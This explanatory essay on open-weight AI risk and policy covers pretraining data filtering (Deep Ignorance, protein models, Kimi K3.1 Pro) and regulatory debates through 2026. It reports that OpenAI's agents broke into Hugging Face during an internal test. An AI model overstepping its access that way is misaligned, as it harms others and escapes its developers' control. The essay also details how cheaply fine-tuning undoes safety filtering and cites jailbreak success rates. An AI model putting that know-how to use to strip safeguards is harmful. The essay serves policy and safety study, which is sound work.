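Few groups have said in advance what result would make them withhold a model. OpenAI's "High" level is the clearest example, because it describes an ability that researchers can test for. EleutherAI's limit of one quadrillion parameters is more precise, but a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. NTIA advised the government to develop thresholds but set none itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests a relative threshold, under which any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones would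 get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring. No model in the lag estimates would have reached it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, according to CAISI.

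## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

Seger et al. and MIRI oppose releasing very capable models largely because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. Both problems would matter less if developers could build in safeguards that users couldn't remove. Developers could then publish models for researchers, hospitals and security teams without also helping someone make a biological weapon, so openness would conflict less with preventing misuse. People would still disagree about who should hold power over AI, and about models that act against their developers' wishes.

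Refusals that a developer adds after pretraining don't last, because further training can remove them. EleutherAI has therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining text.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biology. The idea was Stella Biderman's, and the team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They reasoned that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject is little help with it, even if it never refuses a request.

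They targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless by itself. Because they didn't use truly dangerous information, they could publish most of their methods and results.

The full filter had two stages:

1. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of the unwanted subjects. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
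2. A small language model, trained to tell the unwanted papers from ordinary biology, read the remaining documents and rejected the ones it judged risky.

Searching for words takes almost no computation, and the slower second stage processed less than a tenth of the documents. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

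O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Every model had 6.9 billion weights and the same design as one of the Pythia models. One model's text was unfiltered, and the others differed only in their filtering, so the researchers could attribute any difference in ability to the filter. The strictest version skipped the filter's second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. The version EleutherAI liked best was just as strict in that part but used both stages for the last 50 billion tokens.

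Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that a model could answer with such tricks. On a version of the test that hid the list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology, although the strictest filter slightly lowered one general score. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, EleutherAI says it was surprised that discarding about a tenth of the text did so little harm.

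### How much tampering the models resisted

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The models learned some of it but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden subjects. It had a different weakness from filtering.

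| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Held | Failed |
| Fine-tuning on the missing biology | Largely held | Failed quickly |
| Relevant text supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning and supplied text together | Failed | Failed |

The third row shows the gap that O'Brien and colleagues emphasised most. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one. Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but many models can now search the web. Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to several attacks, but not to the attack in the last row.

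The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would work even better than leaving the subject out. It didn't, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false papers made them more familiar with the field.

Ten thousand steps is a record, but O'Brien and colleagues admitted that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expected good data to be the attacker's main difficulty, since the WMDP data and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. A later paper by other researchers put the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the data is to get. It should hinder an amateur, but a well-funded laboratory could probably overcome it.

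EleutherAI claimed only that its models resist tampering, not that they are tamper-proof. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, went further in a statement published by the University of Oxford, saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The fine-tuned models' higher scores don't support such a strong claim.

### Newer research

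The estimate of under $100 comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from protein sequences instead of words, and biologists use them to predict things like the effects of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

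The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at the rest, and the difference grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Larger models cost more to restore, so the protection might strengthen with scale, but undoing it would have to cost far more to deter a serious attacker. Most of the lost ability also concerned one family, the retroviruses, so filtering can look effective on average even when a model still handles some other viruses well.

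Kyle O'Brien, the other lead author of Deep Ignorance, has become less confident in filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* on LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that he was "somewhat worried" his paper had painted too rosy a picture. In 2025 he had played down the danger of giving a model documents, because a person who could find them could also read them without the model's help. By autumn 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI agents speed up his work enormously even though he knows how to program, and an attacker with the right papers might benefit in the same way. He thinks a lasting solution must also prevent a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject that appears in a prompt, and that this will take new science rather than more of the known techniques.

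People on several sides of the debate have worked together on these problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) sets out a research agenda covering training data, resistance to tampering, realistic tests and monitoring models after release. Its co-authors include Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper arguing for keeping some models closed.

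EleutherAI and FAR.AI jointly run the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator. EleutherAI lists it among its programmes for the wider community without naming funders or reporting results, so it is too early to count it as evidence that pretraining safety measures work.

Researchers are also trying alternatives to filtering. *DETER* (2026) proposes suppression during pretraining to resist tampering. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model during training and deletes that part before release.

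### Filtering in the largest models

Several large developers say they filter pretraining data for safety, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models. In 2025 EleutherAI complained that none of them had explained what they removed, how much, or what difference it made. It blamed competition and fear of copyright lawsuits. O'Brien said that Anthropic has since published a filtering study with results similar to those of Deep Ignorance, but found it hard to reconcile both studies with negative results from OpenAI.

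In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most prominent attempt to filter the training data of a very large open-weight model. It belongs to a class of models with about three trillion weights, some 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot had removed material about hacking from the training data while trying to preserve ordinary programming skill. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

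Unlike EleutherAI, Moonshot started with an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* places the removals in the middle and later stages of training. K3.1 Pro therefore probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. In tests by the British and American governments, published by NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

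The filtered model also did better on Moonshot's test than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of its hacking ability but did not reverse it. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like EleutherAI's position in 2021, this allows a dangerous ability that another model already has. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. O'Brien called the results weak and worried that the headlines would hide this.

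Developers have used filtering on very large models, but the public evidence that it resists tampering comes from much smaller ones. Hacking knowledge may also be harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because programmers need to understand a flaw to fix it.

### Abilities a filter might miss

A commenter on O'Brien's posts objected that a model might work out dangerous information from general knowledge. A model that knows enough chemistry and physics could perhaps design a bomb without reading instructions. Preventing this would mean removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model would be of little use. The Deep Ignorance models did not work out such information in their tests, but they were small and mostly answered factual questions.

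The protein study offers some evidence on each side. As the unfiltered models grew, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved about 36% as much without ever training on a viral protein, so they must have learned something useful from other proteins. But they also fell further behind the unfiltered models as both grew, so within the sizes tested, general knowledge made up for only part of what was missing. None of these models reasons through a problem at length as the newest language models do, and O'Brien himself expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve.

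Loss of control is a different problem, because a model that deceives its developers may have a dangerous tendency rather than dangerous knowledge. Filtering has worked poorly against tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost any part of the data.

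Developers can try to shape a model's tendencies by adding text to its training data instead of removing it, as Tice and colleagues did with stories of AI behaving well. However, Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal, cites research showing that such effects can fade during later training. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, since anyone can train it further.

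O'Brien thinks filtering might still help with control indirectly. Many plans for containing an untrustworthy AI rely on computer security, so a model that knew little about hacking would be easier to contain. He has also been studying how much training data discusses the ways developers test and monitor AI. Future models will learn from detailed accounts of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face unless developers filter those accounts out.

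### Knowledge that legitimate users need

Supporters of open models have reason to object to filtering, because it takes knowledge away from honest users too. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might want the virology that a filter removes. Nous Research already opposes refusals for closing off lines of thought. By its reasoning, missing knowledge would be worse, since a user can't restore it by changing the system prompt.

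*Deep Ignorance* doesn't answer this objection. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that harmless biology knowledge had survived. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap so much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. Their results are reassuring for most users, but not for specialists in those fields. The AI company Thinking Machines is offering money for research on this problem, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks whether filters can reliably find hazardous data without discarding large amounts of harmless science. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities, so developers can't yet filter precisely.

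Keeping knowledge of hacking out of a model would hurt defenders. Hugging Face relied on GLM 5.2 to investigate the July attack, and a model that had never learned about hacking might have been less useful. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention.

One reply is that specialists can supply the missing knowledge themselves. A virologist has the relevant papers and can put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. EleutherAI sees an advantage for closed services, which could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers only for customers they trust. Open weights allow no such check, so an attacker who has the papers can do the same.

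Another compromise is for the developer to delete part of a model before release, publish the reduced version, and keep the complete one for approved users. Specialists would then need the developer's permission to use the complete version, a dependence many supporters of open weights want to avoid.

Developers could also give up the assumption that every model should cover every subject. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, quoted by O'Brien, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why models for public services need to be trained on "everything in the world" when they will do only specific tasks. A model for processing benefit claims could be trained without any virology, though this would not help developers who sell a single model for every purpose.

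## Regulation and the concentration of power

Until developers have lasting safeguards, governments could restrict which models people may build or publish. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Nous Research all worry that a few large companies will control AI. Supporters of open models argue that such restrictions would make this more likely, and they usually propose regulating what people do with a model instead. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI told NTIA that open models give more control over a model's abilities and the limits on its use to people close to where it is used.

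### Jeremy Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, made the fullest version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their development.

Howard compared a language model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never help with a crime, so developers that had to give that guarantee could not publish weights. They could only sell a restricted service, while their own staff kept access to the full model. The staff could fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so the developers' lead would grow. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, these developers might have more power than the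 governments meant to regulate them.

He did not expect the weights to stay secret. People who wanted power would steal them, bribe someone for them, or spend the roughly $100 million it then cost to train a leading model. The rules would therefore keep the technology from everyone except the rich and the unscrupulous. A licensing board would decide who could build the technology, which would attract people who wanted to control the board. Since people can train a model by linking home computers over the internet, full enforcement would mean monitoring personal computers.

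Howard argued from his opponents' own assumption that AI could become as powerful as the white paper warned. He thought the rules would be dangerous only in that case. If AI progress stalled, they would be unnecessary but tolerable.

He wanted governments to hold people liable for harm they do with AI, as with other tools. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. Governments could also secure places an attacker would have to go, such as chemical laboratories. He admitted that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but thought it would be smaller than restricting every computer. He also supported requiring developers to publish information about how they built a model, which he compared to nutrition labels.

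The line between building and using a model is less clear than Howard thought. He wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Howard could count a test as a use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside a developer's laboratory, which is much of what his opponents want.

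Liability also works best against people whom the police can find and who have something to lose. It would do little to deter an anonymous attacker, and nobody could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Publishing weights doesn't spread power evenly either. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights, which take up three terabytes at one byte each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Whoever owns more chips can also run more copies. Howard himself feared a future in which a small elite owned the computing power. Open weights help universities and medium-sized companies compete with the largest developers, but they do much less for someone with a laptop.

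### Wide access and public oversight

When a dangerous ability spreads widely, people can also lose their freedom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if anyone could make a nuclear weapon by heating sand in a microwave oven, civilisation might survive only under constant surveillance. A small group that could start an epidemic would have power over everyone else, with no election or court to restrain it. Voters might then accept surveillance they would have rejected before. Scott Alexander expects governments to overreact even to a small disaster.

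Howard warns that governments would create a surveillance state to enforce limits on models, while his critics warn that a catastrophe would lead governments to create one. Which is more likely depends on how much the models help attackers, and researchers have little good evidence about that, especially in biology.

Public oversight is a third option besides private control and unrestricted access. A government could have independent experts test the most capable models, publish the standard those models must meet, let courts review its decisions, and pay for computing power that researchers outside the companies can use. MIRI made a similar proposal, asking governments to fund supervised access to closed models.

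Howard's worry about capture applies to this option too, and Nous made the same point when it asked readers to imagine a politician they disliked controlling AI licences. A government can reduce the danger by giving testing and decision-making to different bodies, so that no single office chooses who may build AI. Even then, oversight of a model's abilities has to happen before release, because nobody can supervise every copy of a published model. Open developers object most to oversight at that stage.

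Leading American developers want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

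### The letter on California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to regulating the models themselves. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and cost over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to test whether their models could cause such harm and take precautions against it.

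Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 8 August, objecting to four parts of the bill.

| Part of the bill | Objection | Change they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable assurance" that a model will not cause critical harm | The bill said only that this did not mean full or practical certainty | A clearer definition, written with open-source developers, academics and businesses |
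| Duty to name tests and results that would give this assurance, including for modified versions | Developers can't certify what other people will do with a model | Duties that a developer acting in good faith can meet |
| A new Frontier Model Division with wide power to decide from 2027 which models the law covers | Start-ups and universities would soon pass the original threshold | Regular updates required by law, with consultation, and looser rules as models prove harmless |
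| Definition of open-source AI | It left out models published with legal or technical restrictions | A broader definition, perhaps written with the Open Source Initiative |

The last request became awkward two months later, when the Open Source Initiative published its own definition, which excludes many of the restricted models the three organisations wanted to include.

They called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and supported the bill's aim of responsible development. They also praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and smaller developers. They thought the law should divide responsibility according to each party's ability to prevent harm. But they thought the bill needed changes to its basic structure.

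The letter argues that a developer can't answer for its users, just as nobody expects the maker of a word processor to prevent ransom notes, which would require watching what people write. The comparison suits everyday crimes, but the bill was about much larger harms. A future model might also supply expertise that an attacker lacks, which a word processor doesn't do for a kidnapper. The letter offers no rule for a model that did help someone kill large numbers of people.

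The bill would not have covered EleutherAI's models. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained with about a two-thousandth of the computation in the bill's threshold, and EleutherAI could not have spent $100 million on a model. The organisations were more concerned about researchers and small businesses that depend on other people's open models. If a company like Meta were held responsible for every modified version of Llama, it might stop publishing the weights.

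A week after the letter, a committee of the State Assembly approved amendments that met some of these objections. They removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard, and exempted people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Other critics, including Anthropic, had also asked for changes, so the amendments can't be attributed to the letter alone.

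The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Hugging Face had made a similar point to NTIA. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the plan for CalCompute. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which they can do while still publishing their models' weights.

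### The European Union's exemption

In 2023 Howard feared that the EU's AI Act would in effect ban open-source models, but the final law gives them a partial exemption. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the model, although uploading it to a site like Hugging Face doesn't count as charging. The European Commission's guidelines also rule out licences that limit the number of users, as Meta's does for Llama. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic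 risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Nous used a tiny fraction of that to turn Llama into Hermes 3.

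### The open-weights letter of July 2026

By 2026 some of the world's largest companies were making the case about concentration of power. After Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). On 24 July, four days after those reports, 25 companies and organisations led by Microsoft and Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Shepard pointed out that the letter did not mention China.

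The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and many military and government systems. They argued that published models let start-ups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. Competition would then reduce costs among model developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. If society relied on a few closed models, a fault or break-in at one company could affect everyone.

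They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying of closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called this the one surprising part of the letter.

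The signatories conceded that weights carry "real and distinct risks" once the developer loses control of them. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is an argument about hacking, and they did not discuss biological weapons or AI escaping human control. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard would protect open models from speculative rules, but it would also allow the first release of a dangerous model, which nobody could then recall.

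Hugging Face was among the original 25 signatories, and EleutherAI and Nous Research had joined by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sold the leading closed models, did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that these companies would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed, while Anthropic declined and published its own position.

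### The White House exempts open models from testing

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government tests for models with advanced hacking ability. On 4 August, officials told developers that open-weight models would not go through these tests, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people familiar with the policy.

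Reports differed on the exemption's scope. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering models made by American companies. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese models would be exempt too. The White House had not published the framework and had no plans to, so outsiders could not check which models it exempted.

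The tests covered hacking, where open models still trailed the best closed ones. But the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do, so it would still apply if an open model caught up. The exempt models are also the ones a developer can't withdraw if a test finds a problem. The government can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's help, as it did with Kimi K3, but only after its public release.

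Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, opposed mandatory rules in general and said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Five Democratic senators disagreed and asked Trump on 4 August to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models.

The administration supported open models, but the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, August 2026).

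### Congress and the concern about China

In early September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans to promote American open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The bill would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, called this a double standard. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid leaving the field to China.

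Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A related draft would place a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, but leave state laws about how people use them. Howard drew the same distinction, but he wanted no government to regulate development.

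A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Trump and Vice-President Vance had just pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models, people familiar with the matter said.

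The same administration was looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a plan to make companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted to bar government agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. As of mid-November, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

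American officials fear that companies will come to depend on Chinese AI, and they accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. On security, the Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model this weak. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as any DeepSeek model. The think tank knew of no public evidence that the Chinese state had hidden a backdoor in a model.

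Favouring American models addresses dependence on China but not the misuse that worries safety organisations, since attackers can use American open-weight models too. A broad ban on Chinese models would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the July attack.

### December 2026

On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, pointing to lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Huang told Congress the same day that "a handful of companies" should not control the freedom to build with AI. He also wanted rigorous evaluation and suitable safeguards for both open and closed models (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*).

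Amazon published its first open-weight model that week, as American companies tried to win developers back from Chinese competitors. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 73% of the text on OpenRouter, a service for choosing between models, and American models 19%. OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model. American apps still accounted for 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

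On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia accepted outside auditors even though the open-weight models they publish are exempt from the government's own tests. None of the three groups signed the accord, but Hugging Face will belong to a signatory if Nvidia completes its purchase of the company.

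The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Incoming committee leaders have also promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia.

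### Commercial interest and principle

EleutherAI has the least to gain financially from its position because it is a non-profit and doesn't sell models. However, one of its funders, the computing company CoreWeave, signed the July letter too.

Hugging Face needs a steady supply of open models for its site, and Nous needs other developers' open weights to build its Hermes models, so restrictions on those developers would hurt both companies. These interests don't make the companies' arguments false. For example, anyone can test whether a computing threshold predicts danger, regardless of who proposed it.

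The companies' commitment to the principle is easier to judge when it conflicts with their interests. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models. If concentrated power is dangerous, Nvidia's power should be a concern too, but none of the measures in the July letter would limit it. Hugging Face also dropped its earlier objection to a dominant investor when it agreed to the sale. Delangue may believe Nvidia will keep the platform open, but the sale still puts more of the AI industry under one owner.

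### What rules the three groups would accept

In 2026, all three groups signed a letter that called for avoiding "premature restrictions" but did not define "premature". Their earlier statements are more informative. In the table, "no known position" means only that the group's main statements on AI policy do not make its position clear. It may have taken one elsewhere. "Licensing" means requiring government permission to develop or publish a model.

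| Rule | EleutherAI | Hugging Face | Nous Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publishes its own training data and code; no known position on a general legal duty | Accepted: strong requirements for all commercial AI products (2024) | No known position |
| Liability | Opposed making developers vouch for what users do; accepted shared responsibility (2024) | Same joint letter as EleutherAI (2024) | No known position on liability law; says tools are neutral (2024) |
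| Licensing | No known position | No known position | Opposed (2024) |
| Pre-release testing | Wanted regulators and researchers to develop tests (2023); opposed SB 1047's version of required tests (2024) | Accepted voluntary tests that others can repeat; opposed SB 1047's version of required tests (2024) | No known position on required tests |
| Limits on release | Set its own limit of one quadrillion parameters (2021); opposed "premature restrictions" (2026) | Favours graded access chosen by developers (2024); opposed "premature restrictions" (2026) | Opposed restrictions on open models (2024) and "premature restrictions" (2026) |

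## Why these groups are confused with rationalists and effective altruists

People confuse EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Nous Research with AI safety organisations partly because the two groups share some staff, money and vocabulary. But the three developers signed a letter against early restrictions on open weights, while several safety organisations want limits that would stop some releases.

Some people think open developers are rationalist or effective altruist groups. Others believe that effective altruists are organising a campaign against open weights, or that everyone who publishes weights is an accelerationist. These beliefs conflict, since a movement campaigning against open weights would be unlikely to run the groups that publish them, but each has some basis in fact.

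### Examples of each mistake

The claim that effective altruists are campaigning against open-source AI is the easiest to document. In his 2023 essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Daniel Jeffries wrote that the "Ineffective Altruism movement" had joined "AI Doomsday cultists" to stop open-source AI by making companies keep their weights and data private. Jeffries, who had worked at the open-source software company Red Hat, was reminded of Microsoft's old hostility to Linux. He also blamed AI companies that wanted licences to keep out competitors, but said most of his opponents meant well.

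Some people with EA ties did want what Jeffries described. That year, Seger and colleagues recommended that developers keep some future models closed, and MIRI has since asked for much more. But Jeffries attributed this aim to the whole movement, even though Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, also gave money to EleutherAI.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a broader accusation in November 2025, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with $1 billion from EA billionaires had caused public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and who traces much of their money to a few EA donors. Her research is evidence about who funds these groups, but it doesn't show that they caused the distrust. Sacks was also talking about attitudes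 to AI in general, not about open weights.

Scott Alexander denied in August 2026 that effective altruists and rationalists were campaigning against open weights, in response to supporters of open weights who suspected them of it. In Astral Codex Ten, he called the suspicion "a reasonable inference" and recalled that he and several others had objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They expected powerful AI to be an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who had it to compete with the leading developers. They did not yet know how much computing power and training it would take. He is less worried now because people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

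Clear published examples of the other two mistakes are few, though they may be more common in conversation. The closest example of EleutherAI being recorded as an EA group is a database entry that lists one of its founders beside an EA donor. The closest example for accelerationism is coverage that divides the debate between EA and e/acc. In January 2024 VentureBeat called e/acc the "polar opposite belief system" to EA, though its reporter also looked for people who belonged to neither and found several. A reader who remembers only the two poles can only class a developer that opposes rules EA donors support as e/acc.

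Some safety researchers think that open developers speed up AI. An EleutherAI member who defended the group on LessWrong in 2022 was warned about "accidental acceleration". The warning was about a side effect of the group's work, whereas accelerationists want AI to progress faster.

### A founder's warning and the group he left

EleutherAI's strongest link to the safety movement is its founders, all of whom went on to full-time alignment research. The best known, Connor Leahy, left to start Conjecture in 2022 and now campaigns against building superintelligence. Journalists who quote him have good reason to mention EleutherAI, where he first became known.

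In December 2024, the EleutherAI entry in LittleSis, a public database of ties between influential people and organisations, listed Leahy under "Leadership & Staff" and described him as a co-founder of both EleutherAI and Conjecture. It still described Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, a post he had given up in March, and listed Open Philanthropy as a donor.

Someone who reads Leahy's warning that AI could cause human extinction, sees him introduced as a founder of EleutherAI, and looks up the group will find him listed among its leaders and an EA foundation among its donors. That reader could easily conclude that EleutherAI is an EA organisation that wants to stop the development of advanced AI.

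The entry describes Leahy accurately but draws a false conclusion, because EleutherAI's position can't be inferred from his warning. When EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023, The Decoder named its leaders as Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. By the time Leahy and his co-authors published *The Compendium* in 2024, he had been running a different organisation for more than two years. That same year, EleutherAI asked California to loosen its AI bill for open developers.

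Readers can also make the reverse mistake. Someone who knows EleutherAI for its open models might assume that Leahy still wants developers to publish their models, whatever those models can do. Describing him as "co-founder of EleutherAI, which he left in 2022" would help prevent both mistakes.

### Forums and vocabulary

People at EleutherAI also post on LessWrong, a rationalist forum. Kyle O'Brien published his doubts about filtering training data there, and Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope posted their attack on counting arguments to tell readers that they were wrong about AI doom. Many alignment researchers read LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work, so anyone who wants to persuade them has a reason to post there.

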